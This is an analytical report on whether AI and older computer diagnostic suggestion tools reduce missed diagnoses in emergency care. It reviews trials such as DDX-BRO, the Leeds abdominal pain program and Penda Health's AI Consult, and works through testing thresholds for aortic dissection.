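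The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20-hour course made physicians less likely to follow wrong suggestions. It may have, but some physicians still followed them after the course. Most hospitals are likely to give staff far less training before introducing new software.

In practice, errors would be much rarer than one case in two. That would lower the total harm but could make each error more dangerous, because physicians who have seen hundreds of good recommendations have little reason to check the next one, whereas seeing several strange ones in 75 minutes may make them suspicious. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves to test the physicians.

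### Errors in discharge papers and research abstracts

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined whether emergency doctors notice mistakes in AI-written text. Neither study tested diagnostic suggestion lists, but in both, the errors were plausible and the doctors were busy specialists.

The first study, posted as a preprint on medRxiv, took place in a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives its main results. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM, and analysed 117 of them. Doctors reviewed the 58 LLM drafts and edited 48. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

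Doctors probably caught the unsupported statements because they had just seen the child and knew what had happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like routine medical language, so doctors have to check the original note to catch it. A wrong entry on a suggestion list may also be hard to spot, since it is usually a real disease that fits some of the symptoms.

The doctors may also have been right not to spend time on the abbreviations. None of the discrepancies in the final records for doctors had serious consequences, and families in the two groups understood their instructions equally well. But 58 LLM drafts are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 2% of drafts contained one, the chance of finding none in 58 would still be about 31%.

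In the other study, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate ones and 23 of the 40 false ones, according to Yesil's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026). They were more willing to act on abstracts that seemed accurate, precise and well structured, but the true and false ones scored about the same on all three.

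Yesil concludes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the acceptance rates were 58% for false abstracts and 78% for true ones, though the sample is so small that even this gap could be due to chance. The task was also harder than judging a suggested diagnosis. An abstract alone gives the reader little to check, whereas a doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism" on a list can check the patient's legs, oxygen level and risk factors.

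### When doctors dismiss correct advice

Ignoring right suggestions receives less attention than following wrong ones, but it may be the more common problem with suggestion lists. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. In the older Isabel experiment, participants who had left out the most likely diagnosis added it only 22% of the time after seeing the suggestions, although Isabel sometimes failed to list it.

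Psychologists measure reliance with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of dissection at 10%, software puts it at 50%, and the doctor then settles on 20%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The right weight depends on how reliable the software is.

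In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students received diagnostic feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. They gave it significantly less weight than people typically give to advice in such experiments, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a Saudi survey that discusses the trial. Adding a standard warning that ChatGPT can be wrong made no meaningful difference. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust further.

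This seems to contradict the Pakistani trial, in which trained physicians made errors by following ChatGPT. The difference may be partly due to timing. Measuring weight of advice requires a first estimate, so the students had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the physicians could read the recommendations before forming a view. This is only a guess, because the participants and tasks also differed.

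Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that assists when patients move from primary care to a specialist. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans in the notes also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

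The paper presents this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes would also look alike if physicians ignored the chatbot, or if it mostly suggested what they would have written anyway. Notes that never change would be a disappointing result for a tool meant to catch overlooked conditions.

### How a system that is right 90% of the time can change nothing

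In an invented example, software names one diagnosis for each of 1,000 patients and is right for 900. Doctors working alone are right for 800. The doctors are right less often for the 100 patients the software gets wrong than for the other 900, because those 100 cases tend to be hard for everyone.

| | Software right (900 patients) | Software wrong (100 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
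| Doctor right without software | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong answers the doctor corrects | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| Right answers the doctor abandons | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Doctor right with software | 780 | 20 | 800 |

For 160 patients, the software is right and the doctor alone would be wrong. Doctors accept the software's suggestion for a quarter of these patients, which adds 40 correct diagnoses. For another 60 patients, the doctor alone would be right but the software is wrong. Doctors abandon the right answer for two-thirds of them, which removes 40 correct diagnoses and leaves overall accuracy at 80%.

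Both rates are plausible. A quarter is close to the 22% in the Isabel experiment. Among moderately experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, the share of correct ratings was about 69% lower when the suggestion was wrong. But the two figures come from very different tasks, and nobody has measured both in the same emergency doctors.

The same reasoning works for any system. Let p be the share of patients for whom the software is right, a the doctors' unaided accuracy on those patients, and b their unaided accuracy on the others. If doctors accept a share u of the available corrections and abandon a share s of their own right answers when the software is wrong, then:

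change in accuracy = p × (1 − a) × u − (1 − p) × b × s

In the example, raising u from a quarter to a half would bring accuracy to 84%, while halving s would bring it to only 82%. Doctors who copied every answer from the software would reach 90%, so here they would do better by trusting it more, even though they would make more errors of commission.

That conclusion holds only if every mistake matters equally. Suppose 1 of the 40 patients who gain a correct diagnosis has a dangerous condition, compared with 4 of the 40 who lose a correct diagnosis. Accuracy is still 80%, but the software has caused three more dangerous misses than it prevented. This could happen if the software is mostly right about common complaints and mostly wrong about unusual presentations of serious disease.

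False reassurance also causes harm, which the worked example in the first section left out. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition that doctors would find without help. A list that omits the condition 15% of the time will omit it for 30 of them. If doctors stop looking because of the omission in just 1 in 20 of those cases, they will miss 1.5 more conditions. If half of those misses lead to serious harm, the list causes about 0.75 serious harms. The lower estimates in the previous section were that the list prevents 2.6 or 0.8 serious harms, so false reassurance could cancel between about 30% and nearly all of the benefit.

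### Remedies and the evidence for them

Doctors could write down their own differential diagnosis before seeing the software's list. They would then notice when the two disagree, and a condition that worried them would remain on the page even if the software omitted it. The habit could also protect trainees' own reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that the convenience of LLMs may lead trainees to generate fewer hypotheses themselves.

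There is little direct evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects clinicians from bad suggestions. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor with chest pain, asked for their decisions, and then let them reconsider after reading GPT-4's advice. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the study cannot show whether doing so helped. People who commit first can still drop a correct diagnosis, as some users did in one of the older studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed. Committing first may also make clinicians more likely to ignore good advice. In the simulated general practice trial mentioned earlier, suggestions that arrived after the doctor had proposed a diagnosis did not clearly help.

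Showing uncertainty could help doctors decide when to trust a suggestion, provided that the software's confidence reflects how likely the suggestion is to be right. Decision2Care's confidence did so on average, since its suggestions were almost always right when its confidence was highest. But a doctor who relied on that confidence would have had less reason to question its few confident errors. Showing a probability beside each suggestion also doesn't help with a condition that is not on the list. To reduce false reassurance, the software would have to show the probabilities of dangerous conditions even when they are low.

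A hospital might instead tell an LLM that a missed condition is much worse than a false alarm, so that it lists dangerous conditions more readily. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions work in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had four models classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, and varied how serious they told the models a miss was relative to a false alarm. The answers shifted consistently in the right direction in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, and the task was far from emergency diagnosis. A hospital would still need to check that the instruction has the intended effect.

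Another common proposal is that the doctor or the software list the findings that do not fit a suggestion before the doctor accepts it. For the patient with "gastritis" in Sweden, those might have included how suddenly the pain began. But in the Pakistani trial, the scoring gave physicians credit for evidence against each diagnosis as well as for it, so they had a reason to look for contrary findings, and planted errors still misled them. The exercise may work better if the doctor or the software also considers which dangerous condition is missing from the list, because looking for evidence against a heart attack will not necessarily bring dissection to mind.

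The evidence for training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from LLMs after AI-literacy training. This is compatible with the Pakistani results, because training could help doctors use correct advice without helping them much to spot wrong advice. Knowing that LLMs can be wrong is probably not enough. In the Saudi survey, 75% of students acknowledged that LLMs can give incorrect information and 72% said they would not trust them blindly, but the Pakistani physicians had learned this too. Practice on cases with planted errors, followed by feedback, might help more than lectures.

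Making answers easier to check may be more promising than asking doctors to be more careful. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Discharge software could show each original abbreviation beside its expansion. A suggestion list could link each diagnosis to the lines in the notes that support it, so a doctor could see within seconds that "heart attack" rests on an old electrocardiogram. For a dangerous condition ranked low, the software could list the findings that count against it and those nobody has recorded yet. If the entry for dissection showed that no blood pressure had been recorded in the left arm, the doctor could measure it.

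## Have suggestions reduced missed diagnoses in real emergency patients?

The main trials with real patients provide little evidence that suggestion lists prevent missed diagnoses. In the 1980s, English hospitals reported large gains from a computer program for abdominal pain, but much of the improvement seems to have come from the paper form used with it. In the Swiss trial of Isabel Pro, patients fared about the same whether or not their doctors used the software. That trial was far too small to measure an effect on rare, deadly conditions, so the software could still help with those.

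### A computer program for abdominal pain

Acute abdominal pain was a good test for an early diagnostic program because it has a manageable number of common causes and mistakes have visible consequences. If doctors miss appendicitis, the appendix may burst before surgery, while diagnosing it too readily leads to emergency operations that patients didn't need.

De Dombal's team in Leeds first compared their program with doctors on 552 patients. The program diagnosed 91.5% correctly, compared with 81.2% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The doctors' accuracy also improved during the trial, and the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended in August 1972, both moved back toward their earlier levels. The gains evidently depended on something that stopped with the trial, perhaps the program's advice or just the extra care that doctors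 take during a study.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger test, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. Junior doctors filled in a structured form for each patient, and a computer used Bayes' theorem to compare the answers with data on 6,000 earlier patients. The table compares the periods before and after the computers arrived.

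| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor failed to recognise a condition that needed emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Decision that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Appendix burst before surgery, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
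| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The outcome in the third row comes closest to measuring dangerous misses, and it fell by more than half. Deaths also fell, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

The computer was only one of the changes that could explain these large improvements. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. A form that asks for a diagnosis would achieve some of that reduction without a computer. At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided the doctors into groups to separate the effects. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and to 64.8% with the form and the computer, so the form accounted for 11 points of the 19-point increase. When doctors also received feedback on their performance, accuracy averaged at least 68% at every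 hospital.

Adams and colleagues thought it would be "facile" to credit the computer with all of the improvement. They believed the package as a whole had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, went further and advised researchers to work on structured data collection and feedback instead of the computer.

A doctor is more likely to ask where the pain began and whether it has moved if the form includes those questions. The form therefore dealt with a cause of error that the computer could not correct, which was doctors not asking them.

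#### The randomised trial

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues reviewed this research for the British health service in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006). They criticised Adams and colleagues for combining eight hospitals that had followed different protocols. They also found only one randomised trial of how such a tool affected patient care, published by Wellwood and colleagues in 1992. In that trial, 40 junior doctors, divided into four groups, saw 5,193 patients with abdominal pain.

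| What the doctors used | Patients | Appendicitis cases the doctor recognised | Patients admitted | Burst appendix | Unnecessary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Form | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Form and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The last three columns are shares of all the patients in each group. Only the difference in admissions was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between doctors. Adding the computer to the form did not reduce admissions. It may have helped doctors recognise a few more cases of appendicitis, but the two groups had only 165 cases in total, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

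This trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the computer. Burst appendices were about half as common in the groups with some form of help, but 46 cases in total were too few to show whether that was a real effect. The computer's answer was available before the doctor's diagnosis in only 39% of the cases in which it could have been. Still, the trial gives no good reason to prefer a computer to a paper checklist, which Liu and colleagues estimated would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective.

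Liu and colleagues also found that, in 13 studies comparing diagnostic tools with unaided doctors, the tools raised fewer false alarms but may have missed more cases of appendicitis (1.34 times the doctors' rate, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.93). They concluded that the tools could help confirm appendicitis but not rule it out. A safety list, however, mainly needs to avoid missing cases.

The programs also looked considerably less accurate when people other than their developers tested them. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), two versions of the abdominal pain program diagnosed between 48% and 62% of cases correctly at three Scottish hospitals, compared with 65% for the clinicians. Sutton saw no useful role for such programs in acute abdominal pain.

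Doctors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Liu and colleagues report that use of the Leeds system at one hospital fell from 64% of cases to 10%. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely a year later.

### The Swiss trial of Isabel Pro

Hautz and colleagues call their trial, DDX-BRO, the first randomised trial of such software's effect on diagnostic error in emergency medicine. That claim overlooks earlier work by Wellwood and colleagues, but the Leeds program they studied covered only abdominal pain, whereas DDX-BRO tested a general list of suggested diagnoses.

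The trial ran from June 2022 to June 2023 at a university hospital, a large urban hospital and two community hospitals. Each emergency department alternated between periods with Isabel Pro and periods of usual care, and the researchers drew lots to decide which departments started with the software. Because every department worked both with and without the software, differences between hospitals had little effect on the comparison.

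The trial was open to patients with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting, or vague symptoms such as weakness. Marcin and colleagues explain in the protocol that these complaints have many possible causes and, unlike chest pain, no agreed procedure for investigating them. Choosing them gave the software more room to help. But the trial excluded patients with chest pain and anyone triage staff judged to be in immediate danger, and many cannot-miss diagnoses occur in those two groups.

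Study nurses screened 15,845 patients and enrolled 1,218. The analysis covered 1,204 of them, 559 with Isabel Pro and 645 without. The main outcome was any of four signs of a possible diagnostic problem: death, unscheduled medical care or a different diagnosis within 14 days, or, for patients admitted to a ward, an unexpected need for intensive care within 24 hours. The staff who judged these outcomes did not know which patients' doctors had used the software.

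In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with Isabel Pro, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

| Outcome | With Isabel Pro | Without | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four signs | 100 (18%) | 119 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Changed diagnosis | 41 (7%) | 60 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 3 days | 30 (5%) | 29 (4%) | 1.23 (0.72 to 2.09) |
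| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 55 (10%) | 42 (7%) | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 67 (12%) | 68 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| CT scan in the emergency department | 221 (40%) | 242 (38%) | 0.97 (0.75 to 1.26) |

Isabel Pro made no difference to the main outcome. Two patients died in the Isabel Pro group and three in the other group. Diagnoses changed somewhat less often with Isabel Pro, which is a favorable result, but the difference could be due to chance.

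The only statistically significant difference in the table is that more patients in the Isabel Pro group needed unscheduled care within seven days. If the software's list falsely reassured doctors, they could send more patients home too early. However, the gap had mostly closed a week later, because another 12 patients in the Isabel Pro group needed unscheduled care in the second week, compared with another 26 in the other group. Hautz and colleagues also tested 15 secondary outcomes, so one significant result among them is not surprising. The difference is weak evidence of harm, but it is a reason to track return visits in future trials.

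#### The result in women

Among the 613 women in the trial, diagnoses changed in 7% of cases with Isabel Pro and 13% without it (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92). Among men, the figures were 7% and 6%. Hautz and colleagues suggest that women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose, which would make a suggestion list more useful. A benefit for women is also plausible because doctors in the Dutch study of aortic dissection were less likely to list the condition for women.

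But the evidence is weak. The researchers compared the sexes only in a planned exploratory analysis, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Women in the Isabel Pro group were also no less likely to need unscheduled care, although better diagnoses might be expected to prevent some return visits. A new trial would have to confirm the result before a hospital relied on it.

### Why the software made no difference

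#### Senior doctors may already provide the reminders

Hautz and colleagues point out that two people diagnose more accurately than one, so the senior doctor's review of every case may have left less for the software to add. This is reasonable, but the trial can't test it because both groups had the review. If it is right, suggestions should help more where clinicians work alone, as in the Kenyan clinics described below.

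#### Many errors have nothing to do with missing ideas

Written cases leave out some errors that happen in a real department, such as failing to collect a crucial fact. These errors probably explain some of the result.

These explanations don't easily account for how little the doctors' recorded diagnoses and test orders changed. If Isabel Pro had widened their thinking, they should have recorded more alternatives or ordered different tests, even if something else then went wrong. They recorded two or more alternative diagnoses for 9% of patients with the software and 12% without it, and ordered CT scans, ultrasound and MRI about as often with it as without it. Discharge records omit many conditions that a doctor considered and ruled out, so some broader thinking may not appear in them. But ruling out a dangerous condition usually takes a test, and the tests did not change much.

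The process therefore probably failed early. Either the lists seldom contained a useful diagnosis the doctor had overlooked, or doctors saw such diagnoses and did not act on them. The trial's database recorded every list, so the researchers can check how often the lists included the patient's eventual diagnosis. They left that analysis for a separate publication, and it would be better evidence of why the software failed than any of the outcomes above.

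#### Doctors may have used it only because they had to

Study nurses reminded doctors to use Isabel Pro, and doctors skipped it for only 40 of the 559 patients. Leaving those patients out did not change the conclusion. Hautz and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have opened the list only because the study required it, but they think this was rare, based on questionnaires and records of how doctors used the software. This is somewhat reassuring, although records of doctors opening the list don't measure how seriously they considered it.

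#### The trial was too small for the most important question

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 12% to 7% in the main outcome. They took this large effect from before-and-after studies, which tend to exaggerate the benefit of diagnostic software. The confidence interval runs from about 14% to 23% of patients having a possible diagnostic problem with Isabel Pro, compared with 18% without it. A benefit as large as the researchers hoped for is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. For changed diagnoses, the interval includes the possibility that the software halved the rate.

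The main outcome also included many events that had little to do with diagnosis. Two senior doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients who had one of the four signs and 50 who had none, and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. If Isabel Pro had prevented a fifth of the missed opportunities among patients with one of the signs, that would have been a valuable improvement, but the main outcome would have fallen only from about 18% to 16%, which this trial could not have distinguished from chance.

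Even a changed diagnosis is an imprecise measure of a miss. In *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026) found that for 26 of the 101 patients whose diagnosis had changed, the original diagnosis had only named a symptom. As the American emergency physicians argued, such a diagnosis can be a legitimate provisional answer. Two doctors independently judged 100 of the trial's cases and agreed only moderately on whether the diagnosis had really changed (a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also assumed that the diagnoses were correct for another 303 patients who went home and had no later medical care on record.

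Hardly any of this evidence concerns deadly misses. Of the five patients who died, only one had a changed diagnosis, and the change was unrelated to the cause of death. At the first section's rate of serious harm from diagnostic error, 0.3% of visits, about 2 of the 559 patients in the Isabel Pro group would have been seriously harmed. The list in the original worked example would have prevented 0.3 of those harms. DDX-BRO is good evidence that this software did not greatly improve emergency diagnosis, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a list can occasionally save a patient with a torn aorta.

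### Could a list have caught what the doctors missed?

The Swiss results don't show how often software suggests the right diagnosis when the doctor misses it. *The Diagnostic Efficacy of an App-based Diagnostic Health Care Application* (2022) helps answer that question. It reports on 450 patients who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. They answered questions from Ada, a symptom-checking app, under supervision, and a doctor then assessed them as usual. Neither the patients nor the doctors saw Ada's suggestions during the study.

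Ada suggested the final discharge diagnosis for 52.0% of the patients, and the doctors made it for 80.9%. Ada, the doctor or both were right for 87.3%. Doctors would achieve this accuracy if they adopted every correct suggestion from Ada and ignored every wrong one. No doctor became more accurate, although the paper describes the result as a significant increase in accuracy.

The doctors were wrong for about 86 patients, and Ada had the right diagnosis for about 29 of them. It could therefore have helped with about one in three of the doctors' misses, even though it was much less accurate than they were overall.

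Ada's suggestions could also lead doctors to abandon correct diagnoses. For about 159 patients, the doctor was right and Ada was wrong. If doctors had accepted a quarter of Ada's useful corrections, as in the earlier example, they would have gained about 7 correct diagnoses. They would have lost that gain if they had abandoned 1 in 22 of their correct diagnoses for those 159 patients.

The doctors had some advantage in the comparison because they could examine the patients, while Ada had only the patients' answers. The published summary doesn't separate dangerous conditions from minor ones. It reports that patients who were diagnosed early and treated quickly had fewer complications and shorter stays, but this doesn't show that Ada would have made diagnosis or treatment faster.

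AkuSym, a randomised trial in Berlin, comes closer to ordinary use. *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* reports that half of the patients, at two emergency departments and an on-call practice, used Ada on a tablet before seeing a doctor. Comparing them with the other patients can show whether the app changes anything about the visit.

### Would newer software do better?

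Isabel Pro was a reasonable choice for its time. In the 2016 review by Riches and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of any program of its kind, listing the right diagnosis in 89% of cases. Still, Hautz and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to newer designs.

A pilot study of SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs, suggests that better answers may not be enough. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, and the study found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the share of doctors using the software fell from 68% to 30%.

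The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, that would drop to about 17% six hours later. Yesil blames fatigue and the effort of using another piece of software during busy periods. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The fall over the four weeks also resembles what happened to the Leeds program, so some of it may be due to the novelty wearing off.

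Length of stay measures efficiency, and Yesil reports no comparison of missed diagnoses between the units, so the pilot can't show whether SHAKED made patients safer. The pilot does suggest that if doctors must choose to open a system, they will use it least when they are tired, which may be when they most need a reminder.

Doctors can also see a good prediction and not use it. In a Dutch trial called MARS-ED, internal medicine specialists in an emergency department received a machine-learning score of each patient's risk. The score was fairly good at identifying the patients who would do badly, but it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients, according to the medical education site ReachMD. Doctors may find a risk score harder to act on than a suggested diagnosis because it doesn't name a disease. The timing probably mattered too, since they saw the score only after making a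 preliminary plan.

### Clinicians working alone in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, provides another test of AI advice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients without a doctor present. If senior review explains the Swiss result, AI should help more at Penda. However, the clinics offer primary and urgent care, so they see far fewer emergencies than a hospital does.

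Penda also dealt with the problem that undermined SHAKED. Its first LLM tool gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

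During development, Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Clinicians also started to ignore red warnings when there were too many, so the developers adjusted the instructions to reserve red for the most serious problems.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent doctors reviewed visit records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounted to one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

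Those numbers also imply that about 35% of visits without AI Consult included a diagnostic error, compared with 29% with it. Most of these errors can't have been serious, because only about 4% of patients in either group later said they were not feeling better. The reviewers judged errors from clinicians' notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't record the answers could therefore seem to make fewer errors with the tool, even if the patient's care was the same. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, is the one that better note-keeping could most easily produce.

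In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that it failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, although documentation and treatment planning improved. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, described the tool as safe and said it had improved clinical decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

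The Kenyan result weakens the idea that senior review hid a benefit in Switzerland. Clinicians in Kenya had no senior review and received automatic advice from an LLM. Their documented decisions improved, but their patients did no better over two weeks. Hautz and colleagues describe similar results from two older trials of decision support outside hospitals. In Belgium, software that suggested laboratory tests did not change the rate of diagnostic errors among 10,663 patients of general practitioners. In the other trial, with about 1,900 outpatients, a general decision support tool did not improve the quality of care.

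The Kenyan trial doesn't rule out a useful effect either. With about 100 treatment failures in each group, the results are still compatible with a reduction of nearly a fifth. Most patients at such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, and a missed condition may take longer than 14 days to cause trouble.

The main outcome could overlook some missed diagnoses, as one case shows. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound through the stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with the decision to refer the infant to a specialist, saying, "That child would have just gone home." The specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medication, and the child may need surgery. Njeri may be wrong about what would have happened without the tool. But if the infant had gone home and stayed reasonably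 well for two weeks, a trial like Penda's would have counted the visit as a success.

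## What do longer lists of diagnoses cost in tests and false alarms?

When a suggestion list includes a rare, dangerous condition, the patient usually doesn't have it. If doctors often respond with a scan, they may do more than a hundred negative scans for each case they find. This can still be worthwhile if missing the condition would probably kill the patient. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how selectively the software lists the condition, how doctors choose whom to scan, and how many scans the hospital can manage.

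### What follows from naming a condition

The usual test for aortic dissection is a CT angiogram. In *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024) estimate that each scan costs the British health service £154.50 and has a 0.15% chance of causing cancer through its radiation. Scans also reveal incidental findings, such as a spot on the lung that is probably harmless but needs checking. Thokala and colleagues assume that 5% of patients need another CT scan for this reason, but warn that the true figure may be higher.

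A D-dimer blood test costs £7.30, but it is positive in about 43% of patients who don't have the suspected condition, and many of them then get a more expensive scan.

Extra tests and precautionary admissions can also delay care for other patients. Someone waiting for a scan or admitted as a precaution occupies a bed, and a patient with a possible stroke may need the same scanner. In a 2026 interview with Medical Economics, a researcher who had tested LLMs on differential diagnosis asked whether a model might delay a stroke patient's care by an hour while working through conditions that didn't belong on the list.

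### The testing threshold

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out when a test is worth doing. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a second, higher threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The lower threshold matters most for suggestion lists, because they typically include conditions that are possible but unlikely.

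testing threshold = (f × H + t) ÷ (f × H + s × B)

- B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease.
- H is the harm of treatment to a patient who doesn't have it.
- t is the harm of the test itself.
- s is the test's sensitivity.
- f is its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity.

B, H and t need a common unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health.

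The model by Thokala and colleagues provides numbers for dissection and the closely related conditions that doctors treat with it. For the more dangerous type, they assume that 80% of patients are alive two months after a prompt diagnosis, compared with 50% after a miss. Over a lifetime, their results imply that finding a case of either type gains about 1.95 QALYs, so B is 1.95. They value a cancer caused by the scan at only 0.12 QALYs, partly because it would appear years later, so t is 0.0015 × 0.12 = 0.00018. They also assume that the scan is never wrong, which makes s equal to 1 and f equal to 0:

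0.00018 ÷ 1.95 = 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000

About 1 in 980 patients with chest pain has a dissection, so by this calculation doctors should scan all of them. Taylor and Iyer reached a similar result in *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography* (2013), where they also considered kidney failure after the scan and put the threshold for scanning at a 0.03% probability of dissection. But they advised against scanning patients without high-risk features, because starting with a D-dimer test was better when the probability was below 0.6%.

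Neither threshold includes financial costs. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a version of the formula in which t includes the price of the test. In the model by Thokala and colleagues, a scan and its consequences cost about £180. That is equivalent to 0.006 QALYs if the health service will pay £30,000 per QALY, the higher of the two limits they consider. Treating each extra case costs about £13,700, which lowers B from 1.95 to 1.49. The threshold rises to about 0.4%, or 1 in 240. At £20,000 per QALY, the threshold is about 0.7%.

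Including financial costs raises the threshold for scanning more than fortyfold. The dispute over how many people to scan for dissection is therefore mostly about budgets and scanner time, since the radiation does little harm compared with a missed case.

The threshold also differs between conditions. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* uses the same method to get a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). Software that listed every dangerous condition with a probability above 1% would therefore leave out dissection for some patients worth scanning for it, and would list acute coronary syndrome for some patients not worth testing for it.

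### Ten dissections among 10,000 patients

The numbers in this example are invented, though the share of patients with a dissection is close to the real one. Of 10,000 patients with chest pain, 10 have a dissection. A system lists dissection as a possible diagnosis for 9 of those 10 and for 1,500 of the others, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is about 85%. Clinicians scan a third of the patients it flags, finding 3 dissections and doing 500 negative scans.

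The table shows what happens when the prevalence or the specificity changes.

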